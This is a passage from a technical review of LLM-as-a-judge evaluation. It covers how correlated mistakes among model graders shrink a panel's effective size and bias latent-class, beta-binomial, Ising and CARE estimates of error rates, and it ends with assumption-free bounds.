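| Average φ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
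| Effective panel size | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of Dawid–Skene labels | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote if graders were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row comes from simulations in which each grader kept its own error rates but voted independently of the others. Because some items are harder than others, Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them and gave each grader separate error rates for each group.

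On MNLI, all nine graders were wrong about 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right about 290 of them (90.9%), whereas independent graders would have been right about nearly all of them. An evaluator who accepts this panel's unanimous verdicts without checking would therefore accept about one wrong verdict in eleven.

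Alternatives to the majority vote barely helped. On AlphaNLI, the Dawid–Skene model closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the graders' errors were independent, but it did worse than the majority vote on MNLI. Weighting each grader by its accuracy, which requires reference labels, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Kohli reports that stable methods close at most 11% of the gap. A method that weighted graders to cancel the correlations between their errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but fell 2.5 points below the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

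Changing the prompt or the randomness of the graders' output left the effective size at about 2.2. Asking the graders to reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.94 and raised φ to 0.46. Kohli attributes this to the models reasoning in similar ways, which amplifies the mistakes they share.

### Newer models

More recent models share at least as many mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave items from the same three datasets to 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. Their effective sizes imply the average correlations in the second row:

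| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, Kohli's nine graders | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| φ, 32 newer graders | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Effective size, nine graders | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective size, 32 newer graders | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |

The larger panel includes several models from most of the companies, but only 42 of its 496 pairs share a developer. Even if those pairs had made identical mistakes, they would have raised the average φ by only about 0.05, which is too little to explain the increase. The increase therefore fits the trend for better models to share more mistakes, although two panels are too few to establish that trend.

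Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduces the spread of human opinion, for example when 60 people choose one label and 40 choose another. By this standard, the 32 graders were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels per item on the three datasets. A third measure, of how varied the graders' deviations from human opinion are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. A panel's effective size therefore depends on the measure, and an evaluator interested in right-or-wrong mistakes should use the smallest of these figures.

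Choosing a panel's graders carefully helped a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate graders and replaced up to two of them. In every case, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and had more varied deviations. The graders they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. But they needed reference labels to find these panels, and they scored the panels on the same items they had used to find them.

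### Difficulty, training and interpretation

Besides shared difficulty and similar training, a third possible cause of shared mistakes is that graders read the instructions in a way that people do not.

Kohli's data give a rough idea of how much difficulty contributes. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 human labels for each item. The draws are independent, so the simulated people share mistakes only because some items divide opinion more than others. The panels had effective sizes of 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which imply φ values of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. For the language models, φ was 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33, so difficulty of this kind seems to explain between a fifth and a half of the correlation.

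That comparison uses difficulty for people, and an item that is easy for people could be hard for every model. Kuai and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from other models' failures, and they still find pairs of models that fail together more often than difficulty would predict. If anything, their method is too cautious, because it attributes a mistake that all 18 models share to the difficulty of the question. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

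Similar training is harder to measure because companies disclose little about it. Sharing a developer is an imperfect substitute, and its effect varies. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping, φ was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's study, pairs from the same family were only about 0.05 more correlated than other pairs on MNLI, and 0.11 more on RewardBench. Each of the three most correlated pairs on MNLI combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best grader from each of the seven families lowered the effective size from 2.18 to 1.93.

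Graders from different developers may still share training material. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that the released training code for Perplexity's Decider, a grading model built on Alibaba's Qwen, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic examples. An evaluator who pairs the Decider with an OpenAI grader might miss this connection.

Rao and Callison-Burch also provide the best evidence on whether graders interpret instructions the same way. They compared language models with the Decider and a similar model, Jev. Both return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The graders applied written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other material that people had already rated. On all seven sets of items rated on graded scales, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human ratings.

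The graders were often stricter than people, and in the same way. On one set of learners' essays, 36% of the human scores were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4% of the scores from Jev or any of the language models. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as forgiving minor errors, but they have not tested this by adding the conventions to the instructions. Part of the gap arises because they rounded human averages up when they fell halfway between two levels.

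General strictness does not account for all of the shared mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three newer language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had judged the items behind Jev's 84 most confident mistakes on the graded scales. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline already includes each model's strictness, so the excess must come from something about the particular items. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident mistakes, against an expected 47.9%.

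Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable judgements. Jev made 72 confident mistakes on items with several human raters, and 62 of them were on items where the raters disagreed. Wrong reference labels affect every study in this field, because a wrong label counts as a mistake for every grader that got the item right. In the extreme case, if two graders are perfect but 5% of the reference labels are wrong, the measured φ is 1. The effect could be large in Kohli's data, where 36 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine graders got "wrong" came from the third of items people disagreed about most.

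It is therefore not always clear whether the models or the human raters are mistaken. *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental health support, used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as graders, and the three generally agreed with one another more than with human raters. The paper suggests that the models may be detecting something that people miss, and leaves open whether it is useful. If an evaluator defines a wrong answer by human judgement, the models' shared disagreement with people counts as a shared error either way.

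### Evidence for more independent panels

Mistral and GPT-4-Turbo had the largest error correlation in the PaLM 2 trial described earlier, with a covariance of only 1.2%, or a φ of 0.12. This is the highest φ possible for two graders with such different sensitivities, because Mistral missed every wrong trace that GPT-4-Turbo missed.

Pooling the wrong and right traces changes the measured correlation even more. Among the wrong traces, Gemini Pro's and Mistral's mistakes were almost uncorrelated (φ = −0.01). Kohli calculated φ over all 281 traces, which gives 0.50 for the same pair, because both graders passed nearly every trace and so made nearly all their mistakes on the wrong ones.

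However, Kohli's correlations were also high within the three true categories of MNLI, where the average φ was between about 0.34 and 0.48, so they are not a result of pooling. Some of the difference from the PaLM 2 trial is therefore real, most likely because Gemini Pro and Mistral were such poor graders. Their Youden indices were close to zero, and when a grader's verdicts have little to do with the answers, its errors should be only weakly correlated with another grader's. Such independence does not help an evaluator much, because the verdicts also contain little information about the error rate.

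The four small employment classifiers also had nearly independent errors, with correlations of about 0.02. But Corrada-Emmanuel designed them for independence instead of the highest accuracy, and evaluators cannot design commercial language models this way.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large grader on six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. This result is compatible with Kohli's, because Verga and colleagues compared the panel with an outside model, while Kohli compared a panel with its own best member. An evaluator without reference labels doesn't know which member is best, so a panel may still be a safer choice than a single grader. Even a panel with an effective size of two averages out some mistakes. The 21 graders in *SynthAVE* had an effective size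 of only 2.6, yet together they were more accurate than any one of them.

Verga and colleagues also found that the panel was less biased towards its own members' model families. Mixing families can reduce this bias even if the graders share many other mistakes, because each family's favouritism affects only some of the votes.

A different kind of evidence may help more than another language model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) replaced one of the panel's votes on whether code was correct with the result of running tests. The effective panel size did not change measurably, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on items decided by a single vote. Accuracy on all other items stayed the same, because replacing one vote cannot overturn a larger majority, so a correct test result is still outvoted when most of the panel makes the same mistake.

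## What correlated errors do to the estimate, and models that allow for them

Even a small error correlation can push the three-grader estimate several points away from the true error rate, and the result may still look normal. Suppose a model's true error rate is 30%, and three graders have *s* = *t* = 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so their Youden indices are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Each pair shares some mistakes, so their verdicts have a covariance of 0.02 among wrong answers and 0.02 among right ones. This corresponds to a φ of 0.12 to 0.14, well below the averages of 0.33 to 0.49 that Kohli and Li and colleagues measured.

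### One set of verdicts, two explanations

The shared mistakes add 0.02 to each covariance, so the three covariances become 0.1082, 0.0935 and 0.0830. The third moment *T* stays at 0.01764, because the extra covariance is the same among right and wrong answers and the example has no further three-way association. The independence formulas then give

*r* = 0.01764² / (0.1082 × 0.0935 × 0.0830) = 0.371

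and *v* = 0.229, so the estimated error rate is 35.4%.

| | True value | Independence solution |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 35.4% |
| Grader 1: *s*, *t*, *J* | 0.85, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.83, 0.90, 0.73 |
| Grader 2: *s*, *t*, *J* | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.65 |
| Grader 3: *s*, *t*, *J* | 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.80, 0.56 |

All of these values are possible, so nothing warns the evaluator. As in the PaLM 2 trial, shared mistakes make the graders look more informative than they are. Here are the verdicts on 20,000 answers, with the number of wrong answers under each explanation:

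| Verdicts of graders 1, 2, 3 | Answers | Truly wrong, if graders share mistakes | Truly wrong, if graders are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, wrong | 3,621 | 3,348 | 3,581 |
| wrong, wrong, right | 1,279 | 852 | 1,122 |
| wrong, right, wrong | 1,129 | 597 | 905 |
| right, wrong, wrong | 1,079 | 372 | 727 |
| wrong, right, right | 1,171 | 303 | 283 |
| right, wrong, right | 1,621 | 228 | 228 |
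| right, right, wrong | 2,171 | 183 | 184 |
| right, right, right | 7,929 | 117 | 58 |
| Total | 20,000 | 6,000 | 7,088 |

An evaluator sees only the "Answers" column, and both explanations fit it exactly. All three graders marked 3,621 answers wrong. An evaluator who assumes the graders' errors are independent will expect about 40 of those answers to be right, but 273 are. The majority vote marks 35.5% of the answers wrong, so the correction has made almost no difference to the estimate.

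Adding more answers narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value. With 1,000 answers, the 95% interval is about ±5 points and contains the true rate of 30% roughly half the time. With 20,000 answers, it runs from about 34.2% to 36.6% and will almost never contain the true rate.

The size and direction of the bias depend on which answers the graders misjudge together. In the next table, the error rate is always 30%, the graders have the same *s* and *t* as before, and the covariance is 0.02 wherever they share mistakes:

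| Answers on which graders share mistakes | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | 25.8% |
| Right and wrong answers | 35.4% |
| Right answers only | 40.6% |

The estimated error rate falls when graders mark the same wrong answers as right, because their agreement makes those answers look right, and it rises when they mark the same right answers as wrong.

Shared false alarms distort the estimate especially when the model rarely makes errors. If the same graders, with a covariance of 0.02 in both classes, grade a model whose true error rate is 5%, the independence formulas give 23%. The majority vote gives about 17%, so correcting it with the formulas makes the estimate worse in this case.

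Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived the formulas for three medical tests and concluded that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. The resulting error is not always large. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-grader estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders became more dependent.

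### What the two hidden classes represent

The formulas divide the answers into two classes so that the graders' verdicts are unrelated within each class, without using any information about which answers are correct. If the graders are accurate and make unrelated mistakes, these classes are the right and wrong answers. Otherwise, the classes may reflect some other property that the graders respond to.

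Suppose the graders respond only to length. Each marks 80% of short answers and 10% of long ones as wrong, and their verdicts are otherwise unrelated. The graded model's true error rate is 10%, and half of its wrong answers are short, compared with 20% of its right ones. The estimate that assumes independent errors will be 23%, the share of answers that are short, and each grader will appear to have a *J* of 0.70. The true *J* is only 0.21, because each grader marks as wrong 45% of the wrong answers and 24% of the right ones.

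Adding graders would not expose this mistake. If ten graders all responded to length in this way, their verdicts would still be independent within each hidden class, so the model would fit perfectly.

The error rates in such a model are never higher than the true ones. Spencer (2008) proves this in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, building on earlier work by Uebersax. The proof assumes that the true state affects the verdicts only through the hidden class, and that the graders look better than chance. In the length example, the true false-alarm rate is an average of the 10% for long answers and the 80% for short ones, so it cannot be lower than the 10% the model reports.

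Spencer also describes two real cases in which researchers could compare a latent class model with reliable reference labels. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests:

| | Reference labels | Latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 42% | 54% |
| Test 1, false alarms and misses | 40.1%, 33.6% | 12.9%, 15.9% |
| Test 2, false alarms and misses | 36.0%, 37.5% | 13.3%, 23.8% |
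| Test 3, false alarms and misses | 53.7%, 24.9% | 31.2%, 10.2% |

The model more than doubled every test's Youden index. By these figures, the first two tests' accuracy accounted for only about 15% of the covariance between them, and shared mistakes accounted for the rest.

In the other case, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. The latent class model estimated that two of the questions missed only 2.1% and 1.2% of the graduates who had. University records showed that the questions missed 26.2% and 25.0%. The published figures imply that about 60% of the graduates had received such a grade, while the model's estimate was about 45%. A graduate who forgot or concealed a bad grade probably did so on each question, and the model treated those consistent answers as true.

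Language models also give consistent answers that people consider wrong. On the 51 sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's graders misjudged, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", though that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. The graders all seem to apply that label more broadly than people do, and a latent class model would treat their broader usage as correct.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a similar problem in education, where three language models labelled the difficulties pupils had in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models' agreement with one another was higher than any model's agreement with the human reference labels, and higher than the agreement between two human raters before they discussed their differences. The models' majority label had a kappa of 0.57 with the reference labels, no better than the best single model's 0.60. The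 intervals are wide, but the models' agreement with one another would have overstated how well they matched the human labels.

### Competing models of dependence

The obvious remedy is to model the shared mistakes. Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* identifies two ways to do this that underlie several later methods. The *Gaussian random effects* model gives each case a normally distributed difficulty that affects all the tests. The *finite mixture* model assumes that some cases are so clear that every test gets them right, and that the tests make independent mistakes on the rest. Either assumption could be reasonable for language-model graders.

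Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. They also found that with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is wrong. An evaluator could therefore get different error rates from two reasonable models that fit the same verdicts equally well.

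A panel of typical size does not settle which model of dependence between errors is correct. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reviews simulations in which different models gave substantially different estimates. With ten or fewer tests, it was usually very difficult to tell statistically which form of dependence was correct.

*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* is more optimistic. It notes that with more than three tests, a researcher can add correlation terms to the model and check whether the fit improves. It finds no convincing evidence of correlated errors among its own laboratory methods and cites other work in which independence was a reasonable assumption. This check can detect some violations of independence, but it would miss the problem in the length example, where the verdicts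 are independent within the wrong classes.

The alternative is to choose the form of dependence in advance, using knowledge of how the tests work. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* calls this the ideal. A laboratory may know that two tests measure the same substance, but evaluators know much less about why two language models make the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several possible causes for the mistakes their graders shared, including overly literal reading, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks, but they cannot distinguish between these causes with their data.

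Reference labels can settle questions that the graders' verdicts leave open. *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, describes a follow-up by Albert and Dodd in which reliable labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to how the errors were assumed to depend on each other.

### Asking one grader several times

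An evaluator with only one grader might ask it to mark each answer several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the verdicts can differ. If the repeated verdicts were conditionally independent, three of them would be enough to find the error rate, because they would act as three graders with the same *s* and *t*.

A grader tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a grader marks 16% of answers wrong and always gives the same verdict when asked again. If a statistical model assumes the repeated verdicts are independent, the fitted values will be *s* = *t* = 1, meaning perfect accuracy, and the estimated error rate will be 16%, the same as the naive estimate the model was supposed to correct.

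*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured how consistent graders are. Seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts. One prompt left out the reference answer, so the grader had to solve the problem itself.

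They calculated the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, separately for right and wrong answers. It is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item. On the 150 items from the benchmark's easier part, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For Qwen3-32B with the standard prompt, ten verdicts were equivalent to 1.34 independent ones, and infinitely many would be equivalent to only 1.39.

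*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked graders each question 50 times and found diminishing returns beyond about 20 repeats. It treats a high intraclass correlation as a sign of reliability, as designers of psychological tests do. A grader with a high value gives reproducible verdicts, including wrong ones, so repeating a question cannot reveal its mistakes.

#### The beta-binomial model

Zhang and Martinez replace independence with the assumption that each answer has its own probability of being marked wrong. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean *s* for wrong answers and 1 − *t* for right ones. Repeated verdicts on an answer are independent given that answer's probability. One extra unknown, ρ, determines how widely the probabilities vary and is the same for right and wrong answers. When ρ = 0, the model reduces to the independent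 version.

Zhang and Martinez fitted both versions in 42 settings (seven graders, three prompts and two parts of the benchmark) and compared the results with human labels. The independent version underestimated the sum of the grader's miss rate and false-alarm rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the miss rate never contained the value based on human labels.

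The beta-binomial version was much better calibrated. On the easier items, its 95% intervals contained the true error rate in 19 of 21 settings, compared with 13 for the independent version, and they contained the true miss rate in 19 of 21. But the intervals for the miss rate were 53 points wide on average, so they often told the evaluator little. The accuracy of the estimated error rate depended strongly on the grader's Youden index:

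| *J* of the grader | Settings | Average distance from the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points |

Half of the settings in the lowest group had a *J* of zero or less, which violates the model's assumption that the grader is better than chance. All seven used the prompt without a reference answer. This is worrying because evaluators often use model graders when they have no reference answers.

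The model also struggles when the correlation is high. Zhang and Martinez simulated 250 answers with a true error rate of 70% and ten verdicts each, generating the data from the beta-binomial model itself. These are the average errors in the estimated error rate, in percentage points:

| ρ | Majority vote | Independent model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.25 | −4.4 | −4.1 | +1.2 |
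| 0.50 | −6.6 | −7.3 | +1.6 |
| 0.75 | −7.2 | −7.6 | −5.3 |
| 0.90 | −8.2 | −8.4 | −8.2 |

The beta-binomial model removes most of the bias up to a correlation of ρ = 0.50, the lowest correlation measured on the easier items. At ρ = 0.90, the model is no better than a majority vote.

#### How many verdicts are enough

Zhang and Martinez prove that if ρ is known, three verdicts per answer identify the error rate, again assuming the grader is better than chance. If ρ is unknown, four are necessary but not always sufficient, and five are sufficient for almost all values of the unknowns. They give an example in which two solutions predict exactly the same frequencies with four verdicts:

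| | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 50% | 74.9% |
| *s* | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| *t* | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth verdict makes these solutions distinguishable in theory, but an evaluator would need millions of answers to tell them apart. With five verdicts, the calculated share of answers with any given number of "wrong" verdicts differs between the solutions by no more than about 0.01 percentage points.

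An evaluator can tell from the verdicts if the independent version is false. With ten verdicts per answer, there are ten free proportions and only four unknowns, and an excess of unanimous results is easy to see. But the evaluator can't use the verdicts to establish that the beta distribution has the right shape for wrong and right answers separately, or that ρ is the same for both. When a grader gives the same verdict all ten times, the verdicts don't reveal whether it was right or wrong.

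### Modelling pairs of graders

With several graders, a model can include a separate term for each pair. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Let *x*ⱼ be 1 if grader *j* marks an answer wrong and 0 otherwise. Within each true class, the probability of a set of verdicts is proportional to

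exp(Σ *h*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + Σ *w*ⱼₖ*x*ⱼ*x*ₖ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number *h*ⱼ reflects how readily a grader marks answers wrong. The *coupling* *w*ⱼₖ is positive if two graders tend to mark the same answers wrong, beyond what their separate tendencies would produce. If all couplings are zero, the graders are conditionally independent.

The simpler version uses the same couplings between graders for right and wrong answers. A weighted vote then still gives the best label for an answer, although allowing for couplings changes the estimated weights. The fuller version has separate couplings for right and wrong answers, so the best label can also depend on which pairs of graders agree.

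These additional unknowns quickly use up the information in a small panel:

| Graders | Free proportions | Unknowns, independent | Unknowns, same couplings | Unknowns, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 28 | 43 |

Three graders are therefore too few for either version. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not prove that the verdicts of a larger panel determine the couplings and the error rate.

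They prove instead how badly a rule that assumes independence can label answers, even if it knows each grader's true *s* and *t*. In one case, every grader is better than chance, and a moderate majority passes each right answer. The graders' verdicts on wrong answers are correlated, so a large majority usually marks a wrong answer wrong but sometimes passes it. The independence-based rule mislabels the wrong answers that a large majority passes, however many graders there are. The best rule makes almost no mistakes with a large panel, because it treats a large majority in either direction as a sign that the answer is wrong.

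An evaluator can't work out this best rule from the verdicts alone. With a large panel, the evaluator would see three clusters of answers: those that nearly everyone marks wrong, those that nearly everyone passes, and those with a moderate majority for "right". The verdicts don't show that the first two clusters both consist of wrong answers, and the evaluator would more naturally assume that the answers nearly everyone passed were right.

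In experiments, the Ising models labelled items more accurately than methods that assume independence. Six graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was faithful to a news article:

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
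| Ising model, same couplings | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These gains of seven or eight points over the weighted vote are much larger than those Kohli obtained by changing how votes were combined. But Balasubramanian and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the labels, not of the resulting error rate. They also acknowledge that their theorems concern the true parameters, which the software only approximates.

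To test whether graders err independently, one can check for correlations that remain after the model has accounted for the hidden class, or compare how well models predict held-out verdicts. With six graders, these checks can give evidence against independence, but it is harder to tell how much of the graders' agreement comes from accuracy and how much from shared mistakes. Couplings between pairs of graders can reproduce every pairwise agreement rate on their own, even if the graders' verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Once the couplings are free to vary, only patterns among three or more graders can help to separate accuracy from shared mistakes, and the estimate then depends on the assumption that mistakes are correlated only through these pairwise couplings.

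### Separating quality from other shared influences

A shared preference for long answers could affect every grader, so modelling it pair by pair is cumbersome. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several hidden factors. One represents the true quality of an answer, and the others are *confounders*, such as length or style, that influence many graders but are not part of quality. The model also allows direct links between some pairs of graders.

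CARE-SVD, one of two versions of CARE, is for numerical scores. It starts with the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix. An entry in this inverse is zero if two graders' scores are unrelated once all the other scores are known. CARE-SVD splits the inverse into a *sparse* part, with few non-zero entries, and a *low-rank* part, which a small number of factors can produce. The sparse part represents direct links between graders, and the low-rank part represents quality and the confounders.

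CARE-Tensor is for right-or-wrong verdicts and similar data. It uses the sparse part to find three groups of graders with no strong direct links between them. With one confounder, either present or absent, there are four hidden classes: good and bad answers, each with or without the confounder. The method recovers these classes from patterns across the three groups, much as the earlier solution recovers two classes from three graders. The groups must be independent given both quality and the confounder, which is a weaker requirement than independence given quality alone.

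#### Which factor is quality?

For CARE-SVD, Zhao and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable up to their order and sign, so an evaluator still has to decide which one is quality. By default, the method takes quality to be the factor that accounts for the most shared variation, on the grounds that confounders are usually weaker or affect fewer graders.

That may be reasonable for a strong panel on an easy task, but the evaluator cannot confirm it from the verdicts. In the hearing tests, shared mistakes accounted for far more of the agreement than accuracy did, so this rule would probably have chosen the wrong factor. As alternatives, Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the factor that best matches a small set of human ratings, or the one that influences the graders most evenly. The second would not help if all the graders favoured long answers to the same degree.

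The proof for CARE-SVD also makes the demanding assumption that the factors' patterns of influence on the graders are *orthogonal*. This means that if we multiply the two factors' influences on each grader and add up the products, the total is zero. Quality should raise every useful grader's score. If length also raises every score, all the products are positive, so the total cannot be zero. The assumption therefore fails for a bias that all graders share, which is the kind that makes their agreement most misleading.

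Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors, and they propose an adjustment for larger ones. In a simulation, the adjustment helped when the factors overlapped but hurt slightly when they did not. One cannot tell from the scores alone how much the effects of quality and length overlap.

#### Results with small graders

The tests used panels of 11 to 20 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD came closest to the human ratings on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest headline gain was a 26.8% reduction in error compared with the majority vote on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers. (*From Many Voices to One*, an earlier version of the paper, reported up to 25.15%.) Averaging the scores was already much better than the majority vote on UltraFeedback, and CARE-SVD's error was only 9% lower than that of averaging.

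On datasets with two possible labels, these were the percentages of items that each method labelled correctly:

| | Majority vote | Average score | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better | 70.1 | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8 | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
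| SHP | 62.6 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote, the average score and Dawid–Skene on all six datasets. Dawid–Skene was about 15 points worse than the majority vote on the two PKU datasets, which contain human preferences between pairs of answers. Weighting models as if their errors were independent can therefore give much worse results than a simple majority vote, although these results don't prove that shared mistakes were the cause.

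CARE-SVD was the best method on two datasets but scored eight points below the majority vote on SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. An evaluator without reference labels would not know which version to trust on a new task.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for observable features that correlated with the hidden confounders. For scores of scientific peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. On PKU-Safer, the confounder's correlation with length was only 0.12, so length explains little of it. They present these correlations as an aid to interpretation, not as proof of what causes the graders' mistakes.

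One experiment comes closer to measuring an error rate. It tested wrong answers that consisted only of an empty phrase, which earlier research had shown some graders accept as correct. Majority voting passed 67% of the "Thought process:" answers and 56% of the "Solution" answers. CARE-Tensor passed none of the "Thought process:" answers and 37% of the "Solution" answers. For ordinary answers, CARE-Tensor also estimates the size of each hidden class, which would give an error rate, but Zhao and colleagues do not compare those estimates with the true sizes.

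Kohli argues that the small effective size of a panel limits methods like CARE as much as any other way of combining votes. The argument is not conclusive, because Kohli did not test CARE and the formula for effective size gives every grader's mistakes equal weight. If graders differ in how strongly they favour long answers, a statistical model that accounts for this can subtract some of the bias. The model has no such differences to use if all the graders favour long answers equally, and even a large panel's verdicts will not show how much of its agreement comes from that shared preference.

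## Bounds that need no assumption of independence

Modeling how the graders' mistakes are related replaces the assumption of independence with another assumption that can't be tested. An evaluator can instead assume nothing about how the mistakes are related and report a range of error rates. The width of that range depends on what the evaluator knows besides the verdicts.

### Why every error rate fits

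With no outside knowledge, the range is always 0 to 100%. The proof by Chen and colleagues takes one line. Let *p*(*u*) be the share of answers that receive a pattern of verdicts *u*, such as "wrong, wrong, right". If the pattern has frequency *q*_w(*u*) among wrong answers and *q*_r(*u*) among right ones, then

*p*(*u*) = *e*·*q*_w(*u*) + (1 − *e*)·*q*_r(*u*)

If both frequencies equal *p*(*u*), the right side is *e*·*p*(*u*) + (1 − *e*)·*p*(*u*), which equals *p*(*u*) for every *e*. Conditional independence normally rules out this solution because it requires each frequency to be a product with one factor per grader, and *p*(*u*) is not such a product when the graders' verdicts are correlated.

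The plausible assumption that graders mark wrong answers as wrong more often than right ones doesn't narrow the bounds, because the difference can be as small as we like. Suppose a whole panel marks 11% of answers as wrong. If half the answers are truly wrong, the panel might mark 11.01% of the wrong answers and 10.99% of the right ones as wrong, and a similarly small difference would make other error rates fit the same 11%. Chen and colleagues consider three versions of the assumption, one of which is that an extra "wrong" vote never makes an answer less likely to be wrong. The identified set for the error rate is still 0 to 100% under all three.

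The case of worthless graders also explains their earlier theorem about confidence intervals. Worthless graders produce the same verdicts whether the true error rate is 0 or 100%, so a method with 95% coverage must include each of these values at least 95% of the time. An interval must therefore include both values, and everything between them, at least 90% of the time. This applies even when the graders are excellent, because worthless ones could have produced the same verdicts. A method that returns scattered values instead of an interval must still cover, on average, at least 95% of the range.

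### Minimum accuracies from outside

Suppose earlier tests against reference labels show that a grader's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity is at least *b*. The errors it catches make up at least *e*·*a* of all answers, and this can't exceed *p*, the share it marks wrong. At the other extreme, it marks every wrong answer wrong and faults a share 1 − *b* of the right ones, so *p* is at most *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*). Rearranging the two conditions gives

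(*p* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ *e* ≤ *p*/*a*

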